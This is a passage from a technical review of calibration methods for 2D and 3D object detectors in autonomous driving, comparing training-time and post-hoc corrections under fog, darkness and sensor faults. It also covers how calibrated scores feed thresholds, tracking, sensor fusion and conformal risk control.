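log(1 + (correct but low-scored + false but high-scored) / (correct and high-scored + false and low-scored)),

with smooth approximations in place of the counts so that the network can learn from it. BPC lowered the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 12.8% to 10.3% on COCO and from 10.8% to 9.4% on corrupted COCO images. The counts reward separation more than calibration, however. For a group of detections that are right 70% of the time, the count-based penalty is the same whether they all score 0.75 or 0.99, provided that both are above the cut-off.

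*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023), the most elaborate of the three, uses the way a detection transformer refines its queries over several layers. It computes the variance u of the class logit across the layers and multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(u), which lowers the network's confidence when the layers' outputs differ. A logit of 2.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.90, gives 0.88 if the variance is 0.1 and 0.63 if it is 1. Cal-DETR also blends the logits of each detected object with the average over all detected objects and softens the labels to match, so the network doesn't learn only from targets of 0 and 1. The multiplier works like a separate temperature for each detection. It has no offset, so higher variance raises scores below 0.5.

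### The 2024 comparison with post-hoc methods

Kuzucu and colleagues argued that temperature scaling did poorly in these studies because it was fitted to images from another dataset. When fitted to held-out images from the right dataset, simple corrections to an ordinary Deformable DETR did better than all three training-time methods in almost every case. The table gives D-ECE at a detection threshold of 0.3 for COCO. For the changed conditions, it gives LaECE, with detections credited for any overlap with an object.

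| Method | COCO, D-ECE | Corrupted COCO, LaECE | Foggy Cityscapes, LaECE | Obj45K, LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 16.4% |
| TCD | 12.4% | 14.6% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| BPC | 9.8% | 14.1% | 24.7% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Platt scaling | 0.9% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 17.2% |

The fog results are the most relevant to driving. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the corrections only on clear images, but the corrections still removed 39% to 46% of the error in fog. All three training-time methods increased that error. TCD's large gain in fog in the 2022 tests did not recur, though those tests used a different detector and measure.

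On Obj45K, which contains photographs from another source, both post-hoc corrections gave a slightly higher LaECE than no correction, but they reduced LaACE from 35.8% to 33.7% and 33.3%. Kuzucu and colleagues regard this as an expected weakness of corrections fitted on the original data when conditions change greatly.

### TCD and Cal-DETR on 3D detectors

In 2026, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained versions of PETR and SECOND with TCD and Cal-DETR and tested them on clean nuScenes data.

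| Training | PETR, D-ECE | PETR, LaECE | SECOND, D-ECE | SECOND, LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6% | 27.2% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| TCD | 9.6% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| Cal-DETR | 9.3% | 30.1% | 15.5% | 19.9% |

The only clear improvement was in PETR's LaECE with TCD. Cal-DETR also lowered mAP by about one point on each detector, and none of the three settings tested for its label softening brought PETR's D-ECE below its level with ordinary training.

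They blame TCD's reliance on IoU, which drops faster in 3D than in 2D. If a detector places a pedestrian's box, 0.7 m wide, 0.7 m long and 1.8 m high, 0.3 m off along each horizontal axis and 0.2 m too high, the IoU is 0.17, and TCD pulls the score towards that number. But the box's centre is only 0.42 m off horizontally, so nuScenes counts the detection as correct. For Cal-DETR, the researchers point to the imbalance between nuScenes classes, which its developers did not design it to handle. They report results for both methods on clean data only, so the effect of either method on a 3D detector's scores in snow or darkness remains unmeasured.

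### Corrections fitted on clean data

The team tested the post-hoc corrections on MultiCorrupt, fitting them on clean scenes and applying them unchanged to the corrupted ones. The table shows D-ECE on clean data, then the mean D-ECE under corruption.

| Correction | PETR | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% → 13.0% | 15.5% → 22.5% |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5% → 12.0% | 9.9% → 15.7% |
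| Temperature scaling, per class | 5.3% → 10.3% | 7.8% → 13.4% |
| Platt scaling, per class | 4.0% → 8.0% | 2.3% → 7.0% |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0% → 7.4% | 1.9% → 7.1% |

Under corruption, the best corrections got much worse in relative terms. SECOND's error with class-wise isotonic regression almost quadrupled, but it was still less than a third of its uncorrected error under corruption. PETR's corrected error was a little over half of its uncorrected error.

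Beemelmanns and colleagues write that post-hoc methods fall close to the level of the uncalibrated model under corruption, which is true of some PETR results but not of the class-wise D-ECE of either detector. With a single correction for all classes, PETR's error was 12.0%, against 13.0% uncalibrated. Its LaECE was 24.3% with class-wise isotonic regression and 29.1% without. A team that applied the claim to every case might discard a correction that removes 69% of SECOND's error.

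On PETR, class-wise isotonic regression lowered D-ECE by 5.6 percentage points on both clean and corrupted data. It removed the error already present on clean data but not the extra 4.5 points caused by corruption. On SECOND, the increase due to corruption shrank only from 7.0 to 5.2 points. Isotonic regression also lost its small lead over Platt scaling on SECOND, so the finer detail of a curve learned on clean data no longer helped.

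### Adjusting the correction to unfamiliar features

Beemelmanns and colleagues designed their density-aware method to reduce this remaining error without corrupted training data. It corrects each detection's score using the features behind the detection as well as the score itself, in the following steps.

1. **Collecting queries.** The team stores the final object query behind every match in the training data.

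2. **Learning their density.** For each class, they train a normalizing flow, a reversible network that reshapes the complicated cloud of stored queries into a simple bell-shaped one. If h is the flow, the density of a query z follows from

   log q(z) = log N(h(z)) + log |det ∂h/∂z|,

   where N is the bell-shaped density and the last term accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around z. Their flow has 32 blocks, each of which scales and shifts part of the query by amounts computed from the rest, which makes it easy to reverse.

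3. **Combining the classes.** A new query gets a density from each class's flow. The method adds these up, weighted by how common each class was among the stored queries.

4. **Standardising.** It rescales the logarithm of the result so that the lowest 0.1% of training values lie at or below 0 and the highest 0.1% at or above 1, and cuts off anything outside that range. It then subtracts the average for the clean held-out data and divides by the standard deviation. The outcome, d, is 0 for a detection of typical familiarity and −2 for one that is two standard deviations less familiar.

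5. **Changing the temperature.** Each detection gets its own temperature,

   T(z) = T × (1 + γ·tanh(k·d)),

   where γ is 0.2 and the team fits T and k together on clean held-out data by minimising log loss. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, T(z) stays within 20% of T.

Suppose T is 1.5 and k is −1, so unfamiliar detections get higher temperatures. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.72 at typical familiarity. At d = −2 the temperature rises to 1.79 and the score becomes 0.68, which is the lowest it can go, however unfamiliar the features are. This limit prevents extreme corrections, but it also means the method can't lower a score of 0.8 to 0.3 when the detector mistakes snowflakes for a car. Because higher temperatures pull every score towards 0.5, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.36 at typical familiarity and rises to 0.38 at d = −2, when it should fall.

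The density-aware version of Platt scaling lets both a and b vary by up to 20% in the same way. The isotonic version instead forms a weighted sum of the score and d, then fits the rising curve to that sum, so density can change the order of detections and γ does not limit density's influence.

All versions learn from clean data how precision falls as detections become less familiar. They assume that the same relationship holds when the unfamiliarity comes from fog or a broken sensor rather than an oddly shaped lorry.

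### Density-aware results

On average, the density-aware versions had lower errors under corruption than the plain versions, but D-ECE fell only slightly. With class-wise Platt scaling and isotonic regression, it fell by about 0.2 percentage points on both detectors. The results for individual corruptions vary much more.

| Detector and corruption | Platt | Density-aware Platt | Isotonic | Density-aware isotonic |
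|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, snow | 8.2% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| PETR, fog | 6.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| PETR, motion blur | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| PETR, brightness | 9.6% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| PETR, darkness | 8.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| PETR, mean | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| SECOND, snow | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| SECOND, fog | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| SECOND, motion blur | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
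| SECOND, beams reducing | 8.6% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| SECOND, points reducing | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| SECOND, spatial misalignment | 10.8% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| SECOND, mean | 7.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

On PETR, density-aware Platt scaling beat the plain version only in darkness. With darkness excluded, its mean was slightly worse than the plain version's, 8.0% against 7.8%, and the same is true of the isotonic version. Added brightness clearly moved PETR's queries away from their usual range, yet density-aware Platt scaling did no better there. Evidently a drift in density is not enough, and the size and direction of the learned adjustment must also fit the change in precision.

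The improvement under spatial misalignment is harder to explain, since a car in a rotated point cloud looks normal and the same density signal made SECOND's position margins worse. The density-aware versions may lower all scores somewhat. That would help where the plain correction leaves scores too high, as it probably does under misalignment, and hurt elsewhere.

LaECE improved more. With the isotonic version, mean LaECE under corruption fell from 24.3% to 22.2% for PETR and from 11.1% to 9.3% for SECOND. For PETR, all three density-aware versions improved LaECE under every corruption. Part of the improvement may again come from lower scores, because scores that match precision are too high when judged against localisation quality. For SECOND, only the means are usable, because the individual LaECE values don't average to the stated means in any of the three density-aware columns. The D-ECE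 results for density-aware temperature scaling have a similar problem, as a snow value of 7.3% doesn't fit the stated mean of 13.0%.

The density-aware correction helped most in a new city. For the PETR trained and corrected on Boston scenes, D-ECE in Singapore was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version. The density-aware version reduced D-ECE by 29% relative to the plain correction, compared with 3% under the simulated corruptions.

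The normalizing flow takes only about 9 ms for 300 queries on a data-centre GPU. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the queries as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, takes 0.6 ms but loses almost all of the flow's improvement in D-ECE over the plain corrections. With the mixture, D-ECE under corruption was 7.43% for PETR and 7.00% for SECOND, compared with 7.45% and 7.04% for the plain corrections.

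### Fitting on simulated corruptions

A team can also deliberately corrupt its held-out data, keep the labels and fit the correction to the result. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of this idea on image classifiers, using labelled images and five increasingly pixelated copies of them. One version fits a single temperature to the clean and pixelated images together. The other fits a separate temperature to each of the six sets, then uses the temperature from the set whose average top score is closest to that of the unlabelled test images. A sample of 100 test images was enough to choose the set.

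The adaptive version worked well on kinds of damage other than pixelation, and even on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, where it reduced an ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 22.3% to 10.7%. A temperature fitted to clean photographs reduced it to 16.1%, and the pooled version reduced it to 15.9%. On mildly corrupted images, the pooled version did worse than the ordinary temperature because it compromises between conditions. The adaptive version failed on Office-Home, where classifiers had to transfer between artwork, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Its average error there was 14.3%, compared with 14.0% with no correction.

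The adaptive version assumes that two sets of images with the same average score also have the same accuracy. This assumption is doubtful for a driving detector. When a LiDAR turns by 3°, precision drops but the scores hardly change, so the method would select the correction for clean data. The average can also fall for harmless reasons, such as when the street has more distant pedestrians than usual. Salvador and colleagues tested the method only on classifiers. A detector in fog may report fewer boxes, and the average score of the remaining boxes could stay the same or rise.

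### Calibration without labels from the new conditions

A vehicle collects plenty of unlabelled data in fog, and several methods try to use it directly. Many assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have changed but the right answer for any given input has not. Under this assumption, a team can weight each labelled clean example by how much more common similar examples are in the new conditions, then fit the correction to the weighted examples.

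Suppose 1% of 4,000 clean images are dark, compared with half of the images in the new conditions. Each dark image then gets a weight of 50, so 40 images carry half of the total weight. If the clean data has no dark images, weighting cannot help. In tests by Salvador and colleagues on ImageNet-Sketch, two weighting methods raised the calibration error from 22.3% to 38.8% and 52.2%. On Office-Home, however, one of the two had the lowest average error of all the methods, at 11.3%.

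Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, question whether the weights are needed. They prove that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over to new conditions if and only if the inputs that receive a given score have the same average probability of the class in the original and new conditions. The inputs themselves can differ greatly. For a detector, this means that precision at each score must stay the same. Their method trains a second output on the same network to estimate the class probabilities, and penalises differences between its averages in the two conditions at each level of confidence. This avoids extreme weights, but the second output learns only from labels in the original conditions. If fog causes the same errors in both outputs, the averages can agree even though both outputs are wrong.

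Covariate shift reasonably describes darkness, but not a displaced sensor. A sweep from a rotated LiDAR can look normal even though the correct output for the same input has changed, and reweighting cannot reveal that change.

Calibrating to an estimate of accuracy in the new conditions requires no weights. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* derives this estimate from the classifier's accuracy in the original conditions and the measured discrepancy between the original and new data.

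If corruption changed only the share of correct detections, a good estimate of overall precision would be enough to set the offset in Platt scaling. The average score could supply that estimate. Suppose correct detections have an average score of 0.70 and false ones 0.45. On clean data, where 60% of detections are correct, the overall average is 0.60. If the average drops to 0.55 in fog, the share of correct detections must be 40%, because 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55, and the right offset is −0.81.

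The same calculation gives badly wrong results if the proviso fails. When darkness lowers all logits by 1.5 but leaves precision unchanged, the average score drops. The method then wrongly estimates that there are more false alarms and lowers the scores further, although they were already too low.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, use no data from the new conditions. They assume that changes in weather, light or equipment mainly affect the fine texture of an image, and that networks become overconfident by relying on that texture, so they remove fine detail from some of the training images. Since this can make the network underconfident on ordinary images, they also remove from each training step the component that would worsen calibration on unfiltered images. On Camelyon17, a set of medical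 tissue images, the method cut calibration error by 40%. It can be combined with post-hoc corrections. Whether it would help a detector is an open question, and the reasoning about texture does not obviously apply to lost LiDAR beams or a rotated sensor.

### A separate correction for each condition

With labelled data from every condition, a team could fit one correction for clear days, one for fog and one for darkness, and switch between them. This makes the weakest assumptions about how corruption affects the scores, but it needs the most data. Ten classes, ten corruptions and three severities require 300 fitted functions, and combinations such as snow at night add more. At that scale, Platt scaling, which has two parameters, is more realistic than isotonic regression. A team could also keep the slope a from clean data and refit only the offset b, if it has reason to think that corruption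 mainly changes the share of correct detections.

The system must also recognise the condition. If it mistakes fog for clear weather, it leaves a score at 0.8 that should be lowered to 0.64. The opposite mistake lowers a score that should stay at 0.8. Broad condition labels cause smaller errors of the same type. MultiCorrupt's fog ranges from 300 m of visibility to 50 m, so a single offset would probably be too severe at one end and too mild at the other.

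Some sensor faults are easier to recognise than weather. A LiDAR with dead beams returns no points at certain angles, and one that has turned makes stationary objects appear to drift sideways. Once the angle of rotation is known, the software can rotate the point cloud back and correct the box positions, which is a better use of the information than lowering the scores.

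## Using scores to decide: thresholds, missed objects and false alarms

The simplest way for a system to act on its corrected scores is to keep detections that score above a threshold and discard the rest. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed object is compared with a false alarm.

### The cost-based cut

Let λ be the number of false alarms that a team would accept to avoid one missed object, and p the probability that a detection is real. Keeping the detection causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Discarding it causes a miss, which costs as much as λ false alarms, with probability p. The system should therefore keep the detection if

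1 − p ≤ λp, or equivalently p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.1 for λ = 9 and 0.01 for λ = 99, so a cautious system acts on many detections that are probably wrong.

The system has to apply the rule to scores instead of probabilities. Suppose λ is 9 and darkness has lowered a pedestrian's score to 0.08, although 30% of such detections are real. The system discards the detection, for an expected loss equivalent to 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 false alarms. Keeping it would have reduced the expected loss to 0.7, so the wrong score adds 2.0. If the score is instead 0.3 and only 8% of such detections are real, the system keeps the detection. The expected loss is then 0.92, compared with 0.72 for discarding it, so the wrong score adds only 0.2.

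A wrong decision increases the expected loss by |(1 + λ)p − 1|. This is at most 1 for a detection that the system should have discarded, and at most λ for one that it should have kept. Underconfidence can therefore do more harm per detection than overconfidence, although overconfidence can do more total harm if a snowstorm produces hundreds of false alarms. A calibration error affects the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is below 0.6, the system keeps detections that are right 90% of the time even if it scores them at 0.6.

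Taylor and two co-authors found this underconfidence when they applied the rule to YOLOv8x, a 2D detector. They trained decision trees on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images to turn the detector's outputs into probabilities. The calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on other BDD100K images. But on real fog images from DAWN, a small collection of bad-weather traffic photographs, 17% of the detections with probabilities near the 9.1% threshold were real objects. That threshold corresponds to λ = 10, so discarding such a detection has an expected loss of 1.7 false alarms, compared with 0.83 for keeping it.

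If conditions never changed, a team would not need calibrated scores. It could try every threshold on labelled data and choose the one that minimizes λ × misses + false alarms. If precision rises with the score, this threshold is the score at which precision reaches 1/(1 + λ). The threshold suits another detector, or the same detector in fog, only if the same score corresponds to the same precision there.

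Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.1 for three 3D detectors in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They note that this threshold gives each detector a different trade-off between missed objects and false alarms, because their calibration differs. On nuScenes, BEVFusion found 60% of the cars and produced 3,440 false tracks, which are sequences of boxes for a car that isn't there. CenterPoint, a LiDAR-based detector, found 67% and produced 40,172. Some of this difference is due to how good the detectors are, but results at a single threshold can't show how much.

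### Effects on tracking

Detections that pass the threshold usually go to a tracker. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) varied only the detection threshold in several video trackers and found a large, nonlinear effect on all of them. To see how this can happen, suppose a tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in a row. If the score passes the threshold in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the tracker has a 73% chance of confirming the pedestrian in the first three frames. If fog lowers the scores so that only 60% pass, the chance falls to 22%.

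Trackers also use the predicted position error to decide whether a new detection belongs to an existing track. They typically reject detections that lie too many standard deviations from the expected position. For Gaussian errors on the ground plane, a limit set to reject 1% of correct detections rejects 32% if the errors are twice as large as predicted. The tracker then loses the object or starts a second track for it.

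*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) measured this effect by giving trackers identical pedestrian detections and changing only the claimed position errors. The tests used WildTrack, a recording of a public area by seven fixed cameras, with simulated bad weather, image noise and discoloured lenses. One method multiplied all the claimed variances by the same constant. With this method, the real squared errors in the degraded conditions averaged 7.7 times the claimed ones. One of the three trackers tested scored 73.2 on IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps each person's identity. A network that predicted a separate error for each detection reduced the ratio to 1.6 and raised that tracker's IDF1 to 77.6.

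But better calibration did not always improve tracking. On clean WildTrack data, the same tracker had an IDF1 of 95.5 with hand-tuned margins that were clearly too wide and 89.6 with the network's better-calibrated margins. On MultiviewX, a more crowded simulated dataset, the network's margins were almost perfectly calibrated on average in degraded conditions, yet its IDF1 was 56.4, against 57.4 for the overconfident constant. Roberts and colleagues explain that in a crowd, better margins cannot recover missed pedestrians or fully separate people standing close together. They also trained a separate detector for each condition, so the experiment doesn't cover a detector that encounters fog for the first time.

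### When one sensor outweighs another

Fusion gives wrong scores another way to cause harm. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, combine separate camera and LiDAR detectors with Bayes' rule. For each sensor, they divide the density of a score among real pedestrians by its density where there is no pedestrian. This is the ratio f₁/f₀ from the earlier formula for precision. They then multiply:

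odds of a pedestrian = prior odds × (f₁/f₀ for the camera) × (f₁/f₀ for the LiDAR).

If the prior odds are even, the system can multiply the odds given by the two calibrated scores. The table shows how a degraded sensor can dominate the result.

| Case | Camera | LiDAR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes resemble a pedestrian, original scores | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| The same, with the LiDAR's actual precision in snow | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
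| Pedestrian in the dark, original scores | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| The same, with the camera's actual precision in darkness | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

In the snow case, the LiDAR's overconfident score makes a doubtful detection look like a probable pedestrian. In darkness, the camera's score is too low, so the combined probability falls below a threshold of 0.1 even though the LiDAR detected the pedestrian well.

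Multiplying the odds also assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, given whether a pedestrian is present. This is doubtful in fog, which weakens both sensors. Venkatachalam and colleagues therefore estimate the conditions from the image around each detection and use them to adjust each sensor's ratio. On KITTI data with simulated fog, their method kept an AP of about 56% across fog levels, a relative improvement of 14% over fusion without the adjustment.

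In *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of mismatched scores by simulating groups of two to seven cars that shared their LiDAR detections. When all the cars used the same detector, combining their boxes gave an AP of 0.781. AP fell to 0.691 with differently trained versions of one design, and to 0.723 with different designs. Xu and colleagues explain that a weaker but overconfident detector can dominate the result, because non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score even if another car's box is better placed.

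They corrected each detector's scores separately with the function 1 − (1 − s^a)^b, fitting a and b to labelled data. They also introduced a merging rule that favours boxes supported by overlapping neighbours. Together, these raised AP to 0.750 and 0.784 for the mixed groups. AP also rose with identical detectors, from 0.781 to 0.813, so the merging rule probably accounts for about half of the gain. The sensors were intact in these tests.

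Lou, Song and colleagues (2023) tested degraded sensors in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They estimated the uncertainty of each detection, partly from ten runs with dropout, and trained a network to adjust the camera and LiDAR scores before fusion. On 88 real scenes in dense fog, AP for moderately difficult cars rose from 27.8 to 37.2 with one pair of detectors and from 31.9 to 35.5 with another. When they simulated a bright light blinding the camera, AP for the second pair rose from 78.3 to 81.8, almost the same as on clean images.

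Lou and colleagues' measurements also show why a fusion system can't simply favour the sensor with the lower uncertainty. In fog, the position uncertainty of the camera's false alarms rose sharply, while that of the LiDAR's false alarms fell slightly. They measured accuracy, not calibration, and their network may have helped mainly by ranking detections better. The experiment shows that adjusting scores can limit the loss of accuracy from a degraded sensor, but not how much of that loss came from miscalibration.

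*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) also found that camera and LiDAR scores are not directly comparable, though it describes LiDAR-based detectors as often underconfident. It adjusts the scores to maximise mAP, which does not necessarily turn them into probabilities. *UNO* (2019), an earlier fusion paper, cautioned that temperature scaling must be fitted to the specific degradation the system will encounter.

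Good calibration may not be enough either. *Representation Before Weighting* (2026) combined two models that label objects in indoor 3D scans. Recalibration cut their calibration errors from 29.2% to 1.5% and from 43.3% to 0.7%. Yet weighting the models by their calibrated confidence gave an accuracy score of 34.5, slightly below the 34.9 from plain averaging. According to the paper, fusion also depends on which classes each model can recognise and whether the models make the same mistakes. The task differs from driving, but combining two sensors in the same fog could raise the same problem.

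### Conformal risk control

A team can also choose a threshold by setting a limit on missed objects, without pricing false alarms at all. Conformal risk control does this with n labelled calibration images. For each image and threshold τ, it computes the share of objects that have no matched detection with a score of at least τ. Let R(τ) be the average of these shares. If the team accepts an average miss rate of α, the method chooses

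τ* = max{ τ : [n/(n + 1)] × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α }.

The extra term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the system misses every object in the next image. With 100 calibration images and α = 20%, the average share of objects missed in those images can be at most 19.2%. The method uses the highest threshold that meets this limit, because a lower one would add false alarms.

The guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next image is then no more likely to be difficult than any calibration image. The scores need not be calibrated, because the method counts misses directly. The limit applies to the average over many images, so the system can still miss every pedestrian in a particular image.

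Fog breaks this assumption if most of the calibration images show clear weather. Taylor's study tested the consequences with a budget of 20%.

| Test images | Threshold chosen on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all weather together | 25.1% | not stated |
| DAWN, each type of weather | the same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | not stated |
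| BDD100K, night | the same conditions | within the budget | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the budget for fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds met the budget, but at night they produced as many as 117 false alarms per image, which a planner could hardly use. The team also tried to identify fog from camera images so that a vehicle could choose the right threshold, but these attempts failed.

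When the team instead minimised total cost for a fixed λ, separate thresholds made almost no difference, with a total cost 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. The two results are compatible because a fixed miss budget results in far more false alarms per avoided miss at night than by day.

Taylor's team plans to combine the two approaches by applying conformal risk control to λ. The system would use the larger of the user's λ and the smallest value that meets the miss budget in the current conditions. The team also plans to run a full comparison on the BDD100K and DAWN test images and to try to correct the understated probabilities in fog.

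### Objects without a score

A miss budget can also be impossible to meet. Taylor's detector kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, yet 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box, so no threshold could have met a budget of 10%.

Calibrated scores do not limit the number of misses, because they cover only the boxes a detector reports. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) argues for treating misses separately from reported detections. If each box has a calibrated probability p of being a real object, a system can estimate its false alarms and discarded objects without labels. The expected number of false alarms is the sum of 1 − p over the boxes it keeps, and the expected number of real objects it discards is the sum of p over the boxes it drops. A system that keeps eight boxes with p = 0.9 and drops twenty with p = 0.05 should expect 0.8 false alarms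 and one discarded object. If fog has also left five pedestrians without boxes, neither estimate changes, but the system misses about six objects instead of one.

A second sensor closes only part of this gap. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based and a LiDAR-based detector on the nuScenes validation scenes, without added corruption. At a threshold of 0.3, both missed the same 31.2% of the labelled objects, including 37.1% of the pedestrians. The share missed by both rose from 5.2% within 10 m of the vehicle to 58.3% beyond 50 m. Some of these objects may have had boxes that scored below 0.3 or failed the overlap rule, so the share without any box is probably smaller.

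### Rejecting a whole image

Even if single scores can't reveal a missed object, a system might still be able to flag an entire image as unreliable. Oksuz and colleagues included this step in what they called self-aware object detection in 2023. Their system calculates 1 − score for each of the three highest-scoring detections, averages the results and rejects the image if the average is too high. Averaging over all detections worked less well, because most of them are low-scoring noise.

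To set the limit, they needed images that the detector should reject. Their validation data contained only normal images, so they made substitutes by blacking out the labelled objects. In testing, the system had to accept images with mild or moderate corruption, but rejecting the most severely corrupted ones carried no penalty because they might not contain enough information for detection.

The image-level uncertainty rose with the severity of corruption, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. For detectors trained on driving images, uncertainty was higher for an unfamiliar image than for a normal one about 97% of the time. But the unfamiliar images included wildlife and house numbers, which are easier to recognise as unsuitable than a street in fog.

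In driving, this approach can overlook missed objects. If three nearby cars score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, the average uncertainty is 0.08 and the system accepts the image, even if a pedestrian beyond them has no box. An empty road, on the other hand, can look like a failure because it gives no confident detections. A moving vehicle also can't just discard an image, so it needs a fallback, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

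### Weighting errors by danger

So far, λ has given every miss the same cost. A missed car directly ahead is much more dangerous than one parked across the street, and several measures from 2026 take this into account. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. If the closing speed is v, the distance R and the reaction time t, the required deceleration for an object at constant speed is

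a = v² / [2(R − vt)].

A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop for a missed stationary car 30 m ahead, which they class as critical. If the car is 60 m ahead, the required braking is 2.0 m/s². For each missed object, they record the highest required braking over time. For a false alarm, they multiply the average braking by its duration. One false object on nuScenes lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), although the braking required at any moment was moderate.

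Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. Even the critical group overstates the danger, because their filter does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend using the measures to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety. The common 0.1 threshold is a problem for these measures too. BEVFusion's false car detections required far less total braking than those of AB3DMOT, a LiDAR-based system, but its missed cars required more, a pattern that a higher effective threshold would also produce.

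Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, focus on badly placed boxes. Their measure penalises a box that leaves part of an object uncovered from the vehicle's viewpoint or places the object's near side too far away. In their earlier driving simulations, this measure combined with NDS had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP. Training a complete driving system, SparseDrive, to place more weight on the near parts of objects reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Kaul and colleagues measured calibration, and mAP and NDS do not measure it either.

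The calculations by Kaul and colleagues need labelled objects, so a vehicle can't use them while driving. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a way to predict how critical it is to detect a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, taking uncertain movement into account. Such a prediction could set a separate λ for each detection. A possible pedestrian directly ahead might get λ = 99 and a cut of 0.01, while a possible parked car on another street might get λ = 1 and a cut of 0.5. Scores would then have to be reliable near 0.01, but the calibration tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues started at a threshold of 0.05, so they don't cover the low scores needed for the most cautious decisions.
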